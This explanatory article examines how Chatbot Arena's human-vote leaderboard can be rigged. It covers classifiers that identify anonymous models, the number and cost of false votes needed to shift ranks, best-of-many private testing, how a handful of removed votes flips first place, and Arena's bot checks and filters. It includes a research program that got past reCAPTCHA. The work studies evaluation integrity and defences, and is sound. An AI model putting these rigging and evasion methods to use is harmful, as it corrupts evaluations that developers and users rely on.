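Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a case of successful rigging on Arena. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) includes a note from Arena saying that, as of January 2025, it was not aware of any attempt to manipulate its leaderboard. Angelopoulos, now Arena's chief executive, and Chiang, who led its founding paper, were co-authors. But the statement is nearly two years old, and a platform can easily miss a rigger who votes like an ordinary enthusiast. An anonymous online poster has claimed to have rigged Arena votes and made thousands of dollars on prediction markets, but nobody appears to have verified the story.

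On 13 October 2024, Zhao and colleagues had a program send 100 prompts to the live Arena site and vote on the answers, and Arena's bot detection did not stop it. The program voted "tie" every time to avoid contaminating the data, and a hundred ties among two million votes would have had almost no effect on the scores. The test shows that a program could vote on Arena at that time, but not that anyone could have kept this up for the tens of thousands of battles that rigging may require. Arena has added defences since.

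### Why rigged votes do more harm than random ones

Suppose a rigger casts a share *r* of the votes between models A and B, always for A, and A wins a share *p* of the honest votes. Then:

recorded win rate = (1 − r)p + r

If models A and B are equally good and a rigger who always votes for A casts 10% of the votes, A wins half of the honest 90% and all of the rigger's 10%, for a total of 55%. This makes A appear to lead by about 35 Elo points. If the same 10% had been cast at random, A's share would have stayed at 50%.

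Unlike random votes, rigged votes can systematically reverse a lead, and very few are needed when the models are close. The table gives the share of votes a rigger would have to cast for the weaker of two models to tie the stronger.

| True deficit in points | Share of rigged votes needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 5 | 1.4% |
| 10 | 2.8% |
| 50 | 12.5% |
| 100 | 21.9% |

Adjacent models in Arena's top fifty are about one point apart, so three votes in a thousand could be enough to reverse the order of a typical pair. A change that small would hardly affect the rank spread, but it could still decide a bet on which model is in first place.

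### Recognising a model by its answers

Voters could favour a particular model even though Arena hides the models' names and discards votes if an answer names its model. Models differ in word choice, formatting and answer length, and a simple program can learn to tell them apart by these differences.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues tested this on 22 models from Arena's leaderboard. They used 200 prompts of each of eight types and collected 50 answers per model to each prompt. For every prompt and target model, they trained a basic statistical classifier to distinguish the target's answers from those of the other models. Half of the examples came from the target, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

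A classifier that used only word counts correctly classified 92% to 96% of answers for the seven models whose results on English prompts the paper lists. One that used only answer length was correct for 63% to 78%. With the type of prompt that made answers easiest to classify, accuracy exceeded 95% for most models.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, trained a classifier for a harder task, identifying which of 25 models had written an answer. It was right 77% to 80% of the time on prompts it had not seen in training. They also tested it on 360 answers collected from Arena itself. It identified 328 correctly, but the answers came from only three models, and half were responses to prompts used in training.

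A developer can promote its own model more easily than it can push down a rival's, at least if the rival's wording is not unusual. It can keep a record of everything its own model writes, and it can calculate how likely the model would have been to produce a given text. Zhao and colleagues used that calculation on three models and recognised 91% to 100% of the target model's answers, while wrongly flagging 10% to 13% of other answers.

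### How many votes it takes

To estimate how much rigging it takes to change a model's rank, Huang, Nasr and colleagues added simulated rigged votes to a log of about 1.7 million real ones. The simulated rigger identified models with 95% accuracy, voted for or against the target model whenever it seemed to be present, and otherwise did not vote. After every 1,000 battles, they recalculated all the scores and checked the target's rank. The table shows the results for the top five models in the log.

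| Model, with its rank | Votes already in the log | Rigged votes to rise one place | Rigged votes to fall one place | Rigged votes to reach first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest (1) | 14,514 | – | 557 | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, experimental (2) | 20,071 | 696 | 454 | 696 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 (3) | 77,509 | 903 | 3,125 | 1,668 |
| GPT-4o-mini (4) | 19,307 | 1,236 | 163 | 1,880 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (5) | 47,703 | 322 | – | 3,127 |

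According to the paper, moving a model by one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes. This is usually right, but the paper's table has two exceptions, which took 1,236 and 3,125 votes. One-place moves took fewer votes at the bottom of the leaderboard, between 126 and 259. Raising the last of the 129 models by four places took 381 votes.

The number of false votes needed to shift a model's rating depends partly on how many votes the model already has. By a rough calculation, one false win against an equal opponent raises the rating of a model with 20,000 votes by about 0.017 points and that of a model with 77,500 votes by less than 0.005. A newly listed model with 1,000 votes would gain about a third of a point from each false win, so 100 false wins would raise its rating by about 30 points.

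The effect of a false vote also depends on how often the model wins without help. If a leading model wins 65% of its battles, an honest vote gives it 0.65 of a win on average, so a false win adds only 0.35 of a win, while a false loss takes away 0.65. For models at the bottom of the table, a false win has more effect than a false loss.

GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which ranked fourth and fifth, show both effects. A rigger could swap them by casting either 322 votes for Claude or 163 against GPT-4o-mini. The second method takes fewer votes because GPT-4o-mini had fewer than half as many votes in the log as Claude, so each new one moved it further, and because the votes against it were false losses for a strong model.

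### Why 696 votes took 45,000 battles

A rigger cannot choose which models to compare. Each battle includes two of the 129 models, so if Arena draws them evenly, a given model appears in about 1.55% of battles. Raising Gemini 1.5 Pro from second to first took 696 votes, which required going through 45,000 battles. Raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth to first took 206,000 battles, and raising the last-ranked model four places took 24,000.

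At one minute per battle, 45,000 battles would take one person 750 hours. An attacker would therefore need helpers or a program, and the platform can look for signs of either.

One row of the paper's results does not fit this arithmetic. In that row, GPT-4o-mini rises from fourth to third with 1,236 votes in 24,000 battles, which would mean the model appeared in 5% of them. Either the vote count or the battle count is probably wrong.

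The vote counts also seem to leave out the classifier's mistakes, since the published figure of 696 matches the number of battles in which the target really appeared. The target is absent from more than 98% of battles. If a classifier with 95% accuracy wrongly reports the target in 5% of those, 45,000 battles produce about 2,200 false alarms and only about 660 correct identifications. A rigger who acted on every report would cast nearly 2,900 votes, most of them for the wrong models. These stray votes would have little effect on the target's rank because they are spread over the whole field, but they would give the platform more votes to examine.

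New models can be much easier to target because they may appear in more battles. In Zhao and colleagues' 100 live battles, 20% of the answers came from two versions of Yi-Lightning, a model released two days later. The two versions appeared about equally often, so each took part in roughly one battle in five. At that rate, an attacker would need about 3,500 battles to get 696 with the target. A hundred battles is a small sample, and Arena's current policy typically gives models equal odds of appearing. But a developer knows when its own model is about to launch, and any extra exposure would come when the model has few votes and each false vote has the most effect.

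### Votes between other models

Min and colleagues found a way to use battles in which the target model does not appear. Because Arena fits all the scores together, a vote can change the rank of a model that was not in the battle. Suppose the target, A, is ranked just behind B. In a battle between B and C, a vote for C lowers B's score and may let A pass B.

False votes can also raise A's score through its past opponents. If A has won 60% of its battles with C, the fitted scores tend to put A about 70 points above C. False votes that raise C's score therefore raise A's too, as far as A's other results allow.

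In one version of the method, the rigger's software identifies both models in a battle and calculates how each possible vote would change the gap between the target and the model directly above it. It then picks the option that helps the target most, which may be a tie or no vote. This version needs the log of past votes, but another approximates the calculation from the scores that Arena publishes.

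The researchers first tested the idea under ideal conditions, in which the rigger knew the name of every model. They used 1.7 million old votes on 129 models and simulated 20,000 new battles. A rigger who acted only when the target model appeared raised it by four places on average, while one who tried to use every battle raised it by about ten.

They then ran a test in which the target never appeared. The strategy of voting only for the target had no effect, but votes between other models still raised the target's rank by five or six places. This is the clearest evidence that the indirect effect is real.

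Even when the rigger could not identify the models in half of the battles, the target rose by four to six places. When other people cast 100,000 honest votes at the same time, it rose by eight to ten places. However, the target started around 92nd place in these tests, so they provide little evidence of how easily a rigger could take first place.

A more realistic simulation used the imperfect classifier on 25 models and about 23,000 votes. The target rose by five places on average when the rigger had the past votes, and by three when the rigger had only the published scores. Rigging votes only when the target appeared raised it by fewer than two places, even with perfect identification. Each false vote has more effect among so few votes than it would on Arena.

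### Two ways of counting votes

The two papers seem to disagree about how many votes rigging takes. Huang, Nasr and colleagues say that most one-place moves take fewer than 1,000 votes. Min and colleagues cite the same results but say that moving a model one place takes more than 10,000.

The two groups of researchers count votes differently. Huang, Nasr and colleagues count only the votes that the rigger casts after spotting the target model, and they call every battle, with or without a vote, an "interaction". Min and colleagues call every battle a vote, so their 20,000 votes are 20,000 interactions, of which only about 310 involve the target.

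The two results agree quite well when expressed in the same units. In the simulation by Min and colleagues, acting on those 310 or so battles raised the target model four places on average. Huang, Nasr and colleagues needed 381 votes and 24,000 battles to raise the last-ranked model four places.

A rigger who also votes in the other battles gains more per battle, which would help if the platform limited the number of battles per visitor. But this can put close to 20,000 votes in the log instead of a few hundred, which gives the platform far more evidence for detecting the rigging.

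### Rigging a tenth of the votes

Zhao and colleagues tested what happens when riggers supply a fixed share of the votes. They used the same 55,000 votes and three small models as in their experiment with random votes, but made the false votes favour the target.

| Model | Original rank | 1% rigged | 5% rigged | 10% rigged | 100% rigged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 23 | 21 | 17 | 1 |
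| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 36 | 32 | 28 | 1 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 34 | 34 | 29 | 2 |

With 10% of the votes rigged, all three models rose, by four, eleven and seven places, whereas random votes had moved them in no consistent direction. The formula predicts this difference. The 2024 preprint and the version published in 2025 list the same ranks, but both give the rise from 39th to 28th as nine places instead of eleven. The abstract's summary, that 10% bad votes can move a model by up to five places, also understates the effect of rigging.

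The paper doesn't make clear whether the 10% refers to all votes or only to votes in the target's battles. The size of the moves suggests the latter. Each model took part in at most about 1,800 battles, so 10% would be about 180 votes, enough for a false lead of about 35 points. Ten per cent of all votes would be 5,500, three times the number of the target's battles, and should have moved any of these models to the top.

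Llama-2-7b-chat fell two places when riggers trying to promote it cast 1% of the votes. A vote for a model does not lower its score, so the drop must have another cause. The classifier's errors are one possible cause, since a rigger who mistakes another model for Llama-2-7b-chat will vote for that rival instead.

Zhao and colleagues justify the 10% figure by noting that Arena showed new models more often than others. They did not observe that share of rigged votes, and the live test involved only ties. The changes in rank measured in this paper and in those on the cost of rigging all come from offline simulations on old votes.

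Arena now has many times more votes than the 1.7 million in that log, so moving an established model may take more false votes. But the leading models are now so close that a much smaller shift can change their order. The main results also assume that no defence removes the false votes or stops the rigger from casting them. They are better evidence of how sensitive the scores are than of how easily someone could rig Arena today.

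### Picking the best of many private tests

A developer can also get an undeserved rank from honest votes by privately testing several versions of a model on Arena and releasing the one that scores highest. Some of that version's advantage will be luck, and the losing scores that would reveal this stay private.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* counted the private models that companies were testing on Arena, using battles collected from January to March 2025. Most of its researchers worked at Cohere, a developer with its own models on Arena. They found 27 private models from Meta in March alone, shortly before the release of Llama 4, and ten from Google. Meta had another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for models that read images, for a total of 43.

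The paper calls this an unstated policy that favoured a few companies, and notes that no academic laboratory had a private model on the site in those months. Arena rejects this in its reply, saying that it published its rules in March 2024 and that any developer may test as many versions as the site has room for. It also says it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. However, publishing a rule does not ensure that every small laboratory knows how to use it, and Arena promised to state more explicitly that all developers may test several versions.

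If a developer enters 50 identical copies of a model and each receives 3,000 votes, their scores will differ by chance. Assuming about a third of the votes are ties, the standard deviation of each score is about five points. The highest of the 50 scores is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the model's true score, so the luckiest copy gains 11 or 12 points. Arena's own estimate for 50 tests and 3,000 votes is around 11 points. With ten copies, the gain would be about eight points.

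*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports much larger gains from a simulation, but its figures are inconsistent. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points for ten versions, and another gives about 50 points for twenty. Arena objects that the researchers drew the versions' scores from a bell curve whose width they chose themselves, and that this choice largely determined the size of the gains.

The spread in scores between a developer's versions reflects real differences as well as luck. A developer who picks the best of several versions may therefore end up with a model that voters do prefer, and Arena regards this as a benefit of testing. But a competitor with only one entry has to guess which of its versions voters will like. If developers have unequal access to testing, the ranking partly reflects who could try more versions.

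The researchers also tried private testing themselves, entering two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the gap is ordinary sampling noise because the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlap. This is true, but a developer who publishes only the higher score still benefits from that noise. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

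Private tests give developers data as well as scores. In an experiment by the same researchers, training a model on a mixture with 70% Arena data raised its win rate on Arena-Hard, an automatic benchmark, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena points out that this benchmark uses 500 fixed questions and a language model as judge, so the result does not show how much the model would gain with human voters.

Arena also argues that any lucky bonus soon fades, because a released model keeps collecting new votes. How soon depends on whether the votes from the testing period stay in the score. Arena used to count them towards the 2,000 votes a model needed to appear on the leaderboard, which suggests that they did. If so, a model with 3,000 test votes and an 11-point bonus would still have a bonus of about seven points after 2,000 new votes, when its score would stop being provisional. It would take about 30,000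 new votes to reduce the bonus to one point.

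## How few votes can change a ranking

A careless click, a vote for the longer answer and a rigged vote each enter Arena's calculation as a win for one model over another. How much harm such votes do depends on how many it takes to change the ranking. Some researchers search for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the order. Others calculate how many votes could be false while the claim that one model beats another still holds.

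### Removing the most influential votes

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examines whether removing a tiny share of votes could change which model ranks first. Its main test used 57,477 published Arena votes on 64 models, apparently the same set that Zhao and colleagues scrambled.

There are too many possible groups of votes, even small ones, to remove each in turn and recompute the scores. The dataset contains about 1.65 billion pairs of votes. For groups of 57 votes, or 0.1% of the total, the number of possibilities exceeds 10^194, according to MIT News' *Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable* (2026).

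The researchers used a statistical shortcut called an influence function. They fitted the Bradley-Terry model once, then estimated how much removing each vote would change the score gap between two chosen language models. As with rigged votes, an unexpected result has more effect than an expected one, and each vote has less effect when the models have many other votes. If a model loses a comparison that its scores gave it a 90% chance of winning, the loss leaves it nine-tenths of a win below its expected result, and removing that vote removes the shortfall.

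The software starts with the two models closest in score on either side of a boundary, such as first and second place. It sorts the votes by their estimated effect on the gap, removes the few with the largest effect and refits the ranking model to the remaining votes. The refit is exact. If the two models change places, anyone can confirm the result without relying on the estimates by deleting the same votes and repeating the calculation.

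The test cannot prove that a ranking is safe, because its shortcut can miss a group of votes that matter a great deal together but don't stand out individually. The numbers of votes in the table are enough to change first place, but smaller numbers might be enough too.

| Dataset | Total votes or games | Removed to change first place | Share of total | Removed to change the group tied for first |
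|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% | 29 |
| Arena, text, with a language model as judge | 49,938 | 9 | 0.02% | 75 |
| Arena, images | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% | 125 |
| Arena, web design | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% | 160 |
| Arena, web search | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% | 25 |
| MT-Bench, with a language model as judge | 2,400 | 40 | 1.67% | 40 |
| MT-Bench, with human judges | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% | 92 |
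| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.02% | – |
| ATP tennis | 278 | 6 | 2.16% | – |

In the last column, models whose intervals overlap with the leader's count as tied for first, and the researchers counted a change whenever a model joined or left that group. Changing the group usually takes more votes. On web search it takes fewer, because a model just outside the group needs only a small change to join.

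Lower positions on Arena's text leaderboard were about as fragile. Removing three votes changed which models were in the top five, and removing one was enough to change the top ten or the top twenty. Changing the top three required the most removals, at 29 votes.

### Which votes decide first place

The two votes that decided first place were both defeats for GPT-4-0125-preview, one of two GPT-4 versions at the top of the table. It lost to Vicuna-13b and StripedHyena-Nous-7B, two small models that ranked far below it. The paper is inconsistent about which GPT-4 version started in first place, but removing a model's defeats can only help it, so GPT-4-0125-preview must have overtaken GPT-4-1106-preview when those votes were removed.

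In one battle, the visitor asked how to write Python classes that others could install. GPT-4 gave full instructions, while Vicuna's answer was much shorter and broke off mid-word, yet the visitor chose Vicuna. In the other, a student asked for challenging C++ projects to put on a CV. GPT-4 suggested projects such as a compiler and a memory allocator. StripedHyena mostly listed AI applications with no particular connection to C++, but the student voted for it. The researchers had GPT-5.1 compare the answers, and it predicted that a typical user would prefer GPT-4's both times.

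Both votes could be misclicks, or they could be sincere, if the first visitor wanted something short and the student found AI projects more exciting. The calculation is the same either way, because the fit uses only the models' names and the result. Removing a different pair of surprising defeats by equally weak opponents would have had the same effect.

On the Arena text data, every vote that the method removed was decisive and involved at least one of the two models that changed places. Min and colleagues had found that adding votes between other models can also change a target model's rank, but no such case appeared in the removal test.

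By a rough calculation, if GPT-4-0125-preview had 3,000 decisive battles, removing two defeats of this kind would raise its score by about half a point, so the two leaders must already have been almost level.

### Worst-case votes and typical ones

The test picks the most damaging votes in the whole dataset, and removing votes at random has a much smaller effect. When Huang, Shen and colleagues removed a random 1% of Arena's text votes, about 575 votes, the leader kept first place in 77 of 100 trials. When they removed 0.1%, the leader kept first place in 97% of trials. On every other dataset in the table, the leader kept first place in all 100 trials after a random 1% of votes was removed.

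A low number in the table shows that the two leading competitors are close. The researchers confirmed this by deleting the runner-up from Arena's text data, after which it took 38 votes to unseat the leader. With the second- to fifth-placed models gone, it took 63, which is still only 0.1% of the votes. A low number does not show that the votes were bad. In basketball, 17 games out of 109,892 decide which team ranks first, and game results don't depend on voters.

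The researchers suggest that MT-Bench's ranking is more robust because it uses expert judges and carefully written questions. That may be part of the reason, but MT-Bench compares only six models, so its top two are likely to be further apart than adjacent models in a ranking of 64. Percentages also make small datasets look more robust, because the 92 votes that make up 2.74% of MT-Bench would be only 0.16% of Arena's text votes.

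Unlike visitors, a platform can delete other people's votes. Khosravi and Huo note that Arena's public ranking code removes some of the votes on the most frequently repeated prompts, which cuts the log from 1.8 million votes to 1.67 million. If two votes can decide first place, a reasonable choice about which votes to remove can decide it too.

### Dropping, adding and flipping votes

In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) extended the test to cover dropping a vote, adding one, and flipping one so that the loser becomes the winner. They tried this on seven of the same datasets and stopped after changing 5% of the votes. The table shows how many changes it took to replace the model, team or player in first place.

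| Dataset | Dropped | Flipped | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Arena, text, with a language model as judge | 9 | 6 | 21 |
| Arena, images | 50 | 25 | none found |
| Arena, web design | 179 | 12 | none found |
| MT-Bench, with human judges | 92 | 46 | none found |
| NBA basketball | 24 | 15 | 55 |
| ATP tennis | 6 | 3 | 9 |

Flipping votes takes the fewest changes because each flip both removes a defeat and adds a win. Oyarhoseini and colleagues had to remove five votes to change the ranking on Arena's text leaderboard, compared with two in the earlier study, probably because the studies treat ties differently. Oyarhoseini and colleagues count a tie as half a win for each model, while the earlier study's basic fit appears to leave ties out.

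Some of the larger figures seem to be high because the search missed smaller sets of votes. On web design, flipping 12 votes is enough, so removing a couple of dozen should be too. The earlier study found a set of 18 removals, but the smallest this search found was 179. The search also found no set of added votes that would change first place on MT-Bench, although 46 flips should have about the same effect as 92 added wins, well under the 5% limit of 167. This may be because the software could add each possible result only once.

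The paper concludes that changing fewer than 1% of the votes substantially affects the top positions, the overall order and the confidence intervals. Its evidence is strongest for the top positions. It measures changes in the overall order with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair of models in the same order and −1 when they disagree on every pair. Flipping 30 well-chosen votes on Arena's text leaderboard, 0.05% of the total, lowered tau to about 0.985. With 64 models there are 2,016 pairs, so about 15 pairs changed order. Dropping 30 votes reversed about six pairs, and 30 random changes had almost no effect. Fifteen pairs is a lot for so few votes, but more than 99% of the pairs kept their order.

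The effect on the intervals was even smaller. Adding 25 well-chosen votes reduced the total uncertainty in the scores by about 1%, and dropping or flipping votes had roughly a tenth of that effect.

The researchers also set a stricter test for neighbouring models, in which the lower-ranked one had to move far enough ahead that the two confidence intervals no longer overlapped. This took 13 times as many changes on average. For the models ranked 22nd and 23rd on Arena's text leaderboard, the number of removals rose from 2 to 19. Nineteen removals could separate two intervals only if at least one of the models had very few votes, so this example is a poor guide to well-tested models.

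Removing a whole model changed the ranking more than changing a few votes did. When the researchers deleted the most influential model from Arena's text data, along with the 6.2% of votes that involved it, 28 of the remaining models changed rank, one of them by ten places. But on MT-Bench, deleting a model that took part in 30% of the comparisons changed no ranks. A platform that retires an old model and discards its comparisons could therefore reorder the other models even if all the votes were sound.

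### How many false votes a claim can withstand

Khosravi and Huo calculate a certified corruption budget for claims such as "model A is better than model B". This budget is the number of false votes that the claim can withstand with a stated level of confidence.

Suppose A wins 55% of 10,000 decisive votes against B, or 5,500 votes to 4,500, a lead of 1,000. If 999 of A's wins were fake, such as votes from a bot, A would still lead by 4,501 to 4,500 among the genuine votes. A flipped vote, where a visitor prefers B but presses the button for A, changes the lead by twice as much because B loses a vote and A gains one. A would still lead after the correction of up to 499 flipped votes.

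In general, if A's share of the votes is 1/2 + *d*, its lead grows by an average of 2*d* per vote. Erasing that lead therefore takes about 2*d* forged votes or *d* flipped ones for each genuine vote. In the example, *d* is 0.05, so it takes about one forged vote for every ten genuine votes, or one flipped vote for every twenty.

The budget also has to allow for the possibility that part of any lead is luck. The method uses an imaginary gambler who starts with one dollar and, at every vote, bets a fixed fraction of their current money on A at even odds. If A is no better than B, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. A fortune far above $20 is therefore strong evidence that A is better.

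Suppose each win for A multiplies the gambler's money by 1.03125 and each loss multiplies it by 0.96875. After 5,500 wins and 4,500 losses, the dollar has grown to about $285 billion. A forged win multiplies the money by at most 1.03125. Dividing $285 billion by that number 759 times still leaves more than $20, so the claim withstands 759 forged votes. A flipped vote replaces a factor of 0.96875 with 1.03125, which raises the logarithm of the money about twice as much as a forged win does, so the claim withstands 373 flipped votes.

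The best bet size depends on how far ahead A really is, which nobody knows beforehand. Khosravi and Huo therefore run 14 sizes side by side and average the results, which lowers the budget in this example to roughly 700 forged votes or 350 flipped ones. In return, the guarantee holds no matter when someone reads the leaderboard, even if an attacker has been watching it and casts all the false votes in one burst.

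The next table shows the method's results for pairs of models in Arena's log of 1.8 million votes, which ends in August 2024. Ties do not count toward either model's lead.

| Claim | Votes on the pair | Wins minus defeats | Forged votes withstood | Flipped votes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B over Llama 3 8B | 14,858 | 2,287 | 2,056 | 1,009 |
| Claude 3 Opus over Llama 3 70B | 11,971 | 1,304 | 1,053 | 517 |
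| Claude 3 Sonnet over Claude 3 Haiku | 6,751 | 400 | 214 | 104 |
| Claude 3 Opus over GPT-4-0125-preview | 7,190 | 222 | 11 | 5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro over Claude 3 Opus | 6,324 | 146 | not certified | not certified |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) over Claude 3 Opus | 6,470 | 69 | not certified | not certified |

In the certified rows, the allowance for luck uses up about 190 to 250 votes of the lead. A model that leads by fewer votes than that has no margin for false votes.

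The number of forged votes a lead can withstand shrinks quickly near the top of the ranking. GPT-4o is one of the strongest models in the log. Its lead over GPT-4 Turbo withstands 345 forged votes, while its lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet withstands 53. These figures treat each claim separately, but a leaderboard makes thousands of such claims at once, and some will look stronger than they should by luck. If the guarantee has to cover every pair together, GPT-4o's lead over GPT-4 Turbo withstands only 225 forged votes, and the method no longer certifies its lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Voters compared 1,963 pairs of models in the last 120 days of the log, and the method certifies an order for 613 of them, about three in ten.

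The budget covers only direct battles between two models, while Arena's ranks depend on all battles, so a budget of 2,056 votes doesn't mean that 2,057 would swap the two models on the leaderboard. The certificate also establishes only that one model has had an edge over the other at some point, which makes it the better model only if win rates are stable. Under a second version, which certifies that a model has been ahead on average so far, the larger Llama model's budget falls from 2,056 forged votes to 1,940, and Claude 3 Opus can no longer be certified as ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview.

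Khosravi and Huo add that the budget counts votes and not people. One person with many cheap accounts could use it up.

### Why two votes and 2,000 can both be right

Two votes were enough to change first place in one study, while 2,000 forged votes failed to overturn a claim in the other, because the gaps between the models were so different. The two versions of GPT-4 were probably within about half a point of each other, while Llama 3 70B was about 105 points ahead of Llama 3 8B in decisive votes.

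Collecting more votes raises the number of false votes a ranking can withstand, but not the share. For two models one point apart, that share is about 0.3%, whether they have been compared ten thousand times or ten million. If careless and rigged votes grow in proportion to a platform's traffic, a larger dataset gives no extra protection against them.

Confidence intervals don't show how few votes can change a ranking, because they shrink as votes accumulate. If two models are equally good, chance alone will often give one of them a lead approaching twice the square root of the number of decisive votes, which is 200 votes out of 10,000 or 2,000 out of a million. A slightly larger lead is statistically significant in both cases, but it is about 2% of the votes in the smaller dataset and only about 0.2% in the larger one. A significant result in a larger dataset could therefore have been produced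 by a smaller share of false votes.

Khosravi and Huo replayed real Arena votes on three close pairs of models, each with 6,000 to 6,500 votes. In each replay they added forged wins for the slightly weaker model in one burst and recomputed a standard 95% confidence interval after every 50 votes. The interval wrongly showed the weaker model ahead at some point in 40% of replays with 100 forged votes, and in all of them with 400. This happened in 7% of replays even with no forged votes, because repeated checking makes a chance error more likely. Their own certificate, designed for forged votes, was wrong in no more than about 2% of replays.

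An ordinary interval can still give a useful count of how many forged votes it would withstand, if it is computed once on a finished set of votes. For the two Llama models, that count is 2,139, close to the certified 2,056. But a leaderboard shows a score and a margin in points, and readers can't convert those into a number of votes without knowing how often the two models were compared with each other.

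Models ranked next to each other near the top of Arena's table are typically about one point apart. After 10,000 decisive votes between two such models, the better one would lead by about 29 votes. Chance alone can produce a much larger lead, so there would be no meaningful figure to report for how many votes it takes to swap them. Two models 100 points apart would finish about 2,800 votes apart.

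## Detecting, blocking and down-weighting bad votes

A few well-placed false votes can change the order near the top of Arena's leaderboard. Arena's published defences against such votes check the visitor's connection, the prompt and the pattern of votes, but none measures whether the visitor read the answers.

### From the visitor's browser to the leaderboard

The first checks are meant to detect bots. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), all traffic passes through Cloudflare, a service that blocks bots, and Google's reCAPTCHA v3 checks every chat and every vote. This version of reCAPTCHA estimates how likely a visitor is to be a program without showing most people a puzzle. In October 2024, the program that Zhao and colleagues ran on the live site got past both services. Bot checks, however accurate, also don't block people who vote at random.

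The next possible barrier is a login that asks for an email address, a phone number or a social media account. Most honest visitors already have one, but a rigger would need many. In May 2025, Arena was planning an optional login, which does little against rigging by itself because a rigger can decline it. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* points out that a compulsory login might change how people use the site, because they would no longer be anonymous.

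Arena has also limited the number of votes it accepts from one network address per day, without publishing the limit. This constrains a rigger less than a limit on battles would. In the simulation that lifted Gemini 1.5 Pro from second place to first, the rigger took part in 45,000 battles but voted in only 696. If the limit were 20 votes per address per day, the rigger would need 35 daily allowances, compared with 2,250 if the limit were 20 battles.

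Arena's software discards a vote if the conversation may have revealed a model's identity. This filter is necessary because asking "Who are you?" revealed the family or maker of each of seven models more than 90% of the time in tests by Huang, Nasr and colleagues. At first the software searched conversations for names such as "Claude" or "OpenAI", but this also discarded votes from people who had asked honest questions about those companies. Since July 2025, Arena has used a language model to find prompts that try to extract a model's identity. Arena reports in its changelog that such prompts account for under 4% of votes.

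Another filter keeps only a limited number of votes on each of the most frequent 0.5% of prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. Someone who sends the same prompt thousands of times then has little effect, but the filter probably also discards many votes from honest newcomers who typed common prompts such as "hello".

In September 2025, Arena began removing votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. Its changelog does not describe the test or give the number of votes removed. In January 2026, Arena started applying its filters more consistently. The rankings hardly changed, so the extra removals were either few or spread fairly evenly across the models.

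Arena's last safeguard was to delay each new leaderboard so that its staff could deal with problems by hand. The delay helps against people who bet on the leaderboard, because removing false votes does not undo a bet that has already paid out.

It is hard to tell which of these defences are still in use. Arena (2026) lists no security measures in its April policy, and its FAQ mentions neither a login nor a vote limit.

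| Defence | Most recent public description |
|---|---|
| Cloudflare and reCAPTCHA | May 2025 policy |
| Login | May 2025 policy, as an optional feature still to come |
| Daily vote limit per address | May 2025 policy |
| Ignoring votes cast after the names appear | Current FAQ |
| Discarding votes where a model's identity leaks | Changelog, July 2025 and January 2026 |
| Thinning out repeated prompts | Changelog, July 2025, extended to images and video in January 2026 |
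| Removing unusual voters | Changelog, September 2025 |
| Delayed publication | May 2025 policy |

The older defences may well still be in place. But Arena tells visitors in its FAQ to submit as many votes as they like, which is hard to reconcile with a daily limit unless the platform accepts some votes without counting them.

Arena has a good reason to keep its detection rules secret, since people rigging votes could use published rules to avoid being caught. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking how many honest votes the filters remove. In the platform's May 2024 policy, Chiang and colleagues promised to publish the method for identifying anomalous users. The 2025 policy promised to release every vote behind the leaderboard, while the April 2026 policy promises only a fraction of the data Arena collects.

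### What each defence costs a rigger

Huang, Nasr and colleagues judge defences by how much they add to the price of an attack. Their formula has three parts:

total cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × c_account + N × c_action + c_classifier

*N* is the number of actions (battles or votes) the attack needs, and *m* is the number one account can perform before the platform stops it. The brackets round up to a whole number of accounts. The other terms are the price of an account, the price of an action and the one-time cost of training a classifier to recognise the target model's answers.

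Without any defences, an attacker could cast every vote from one account at almost no cost per battle. The only significant expense would be the classifier, which Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimate at $440. That figure excludes the attacker's own time, and it is hypothetical because Arena has always had some protection.

The next table applies the formula to the 45,000 battles in the Gemini example. The $2 account price and one-cent puzzle price are invented for illustration, but the $2.20 figure comes from the paper.

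| Defence | What it changes | Added cost for 45,000 battles |
|---|---|---|
| Login, with no limit per account | c_account | $2 |
| Login, with 100 battles per account | c_account and *m* | $900 |
| A puzzle in every battle | c_action | $450 |
| A new prompt in every battle, with its own classifier at $2.20 | c_action | $99,000 |

Requiring a login works only if the platform also limits the number of votes per account, because otherwise a rigger can cast every vote from one account, however expensive it is. The limit in turn works only if accounts aren't free, since a rigger could just open more of them. Tests for unusual voters also reduce *m*, the number of votes a rigger can cast from each account. A test that exposes a rigger after 50 votes has the same effect as a limit of 50 votes per account.

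The last row assumes that a rigger has to train a separate classifier for every prompt. But the single classifier that Min and colleagues trained recognised most models on prompts it had never seen, and a developer promoting its own model may not need a classifier. Forbidding repeated prompts adds much less than $99,000 to such a rigger's costs.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues accept that no defence would stop an attacker with enough money to hire many voters. The practical aim is to make the attack cost more than it earns, which gets harder as people bet more money on Arena's rankings.

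### Testing voters for unusual patterns

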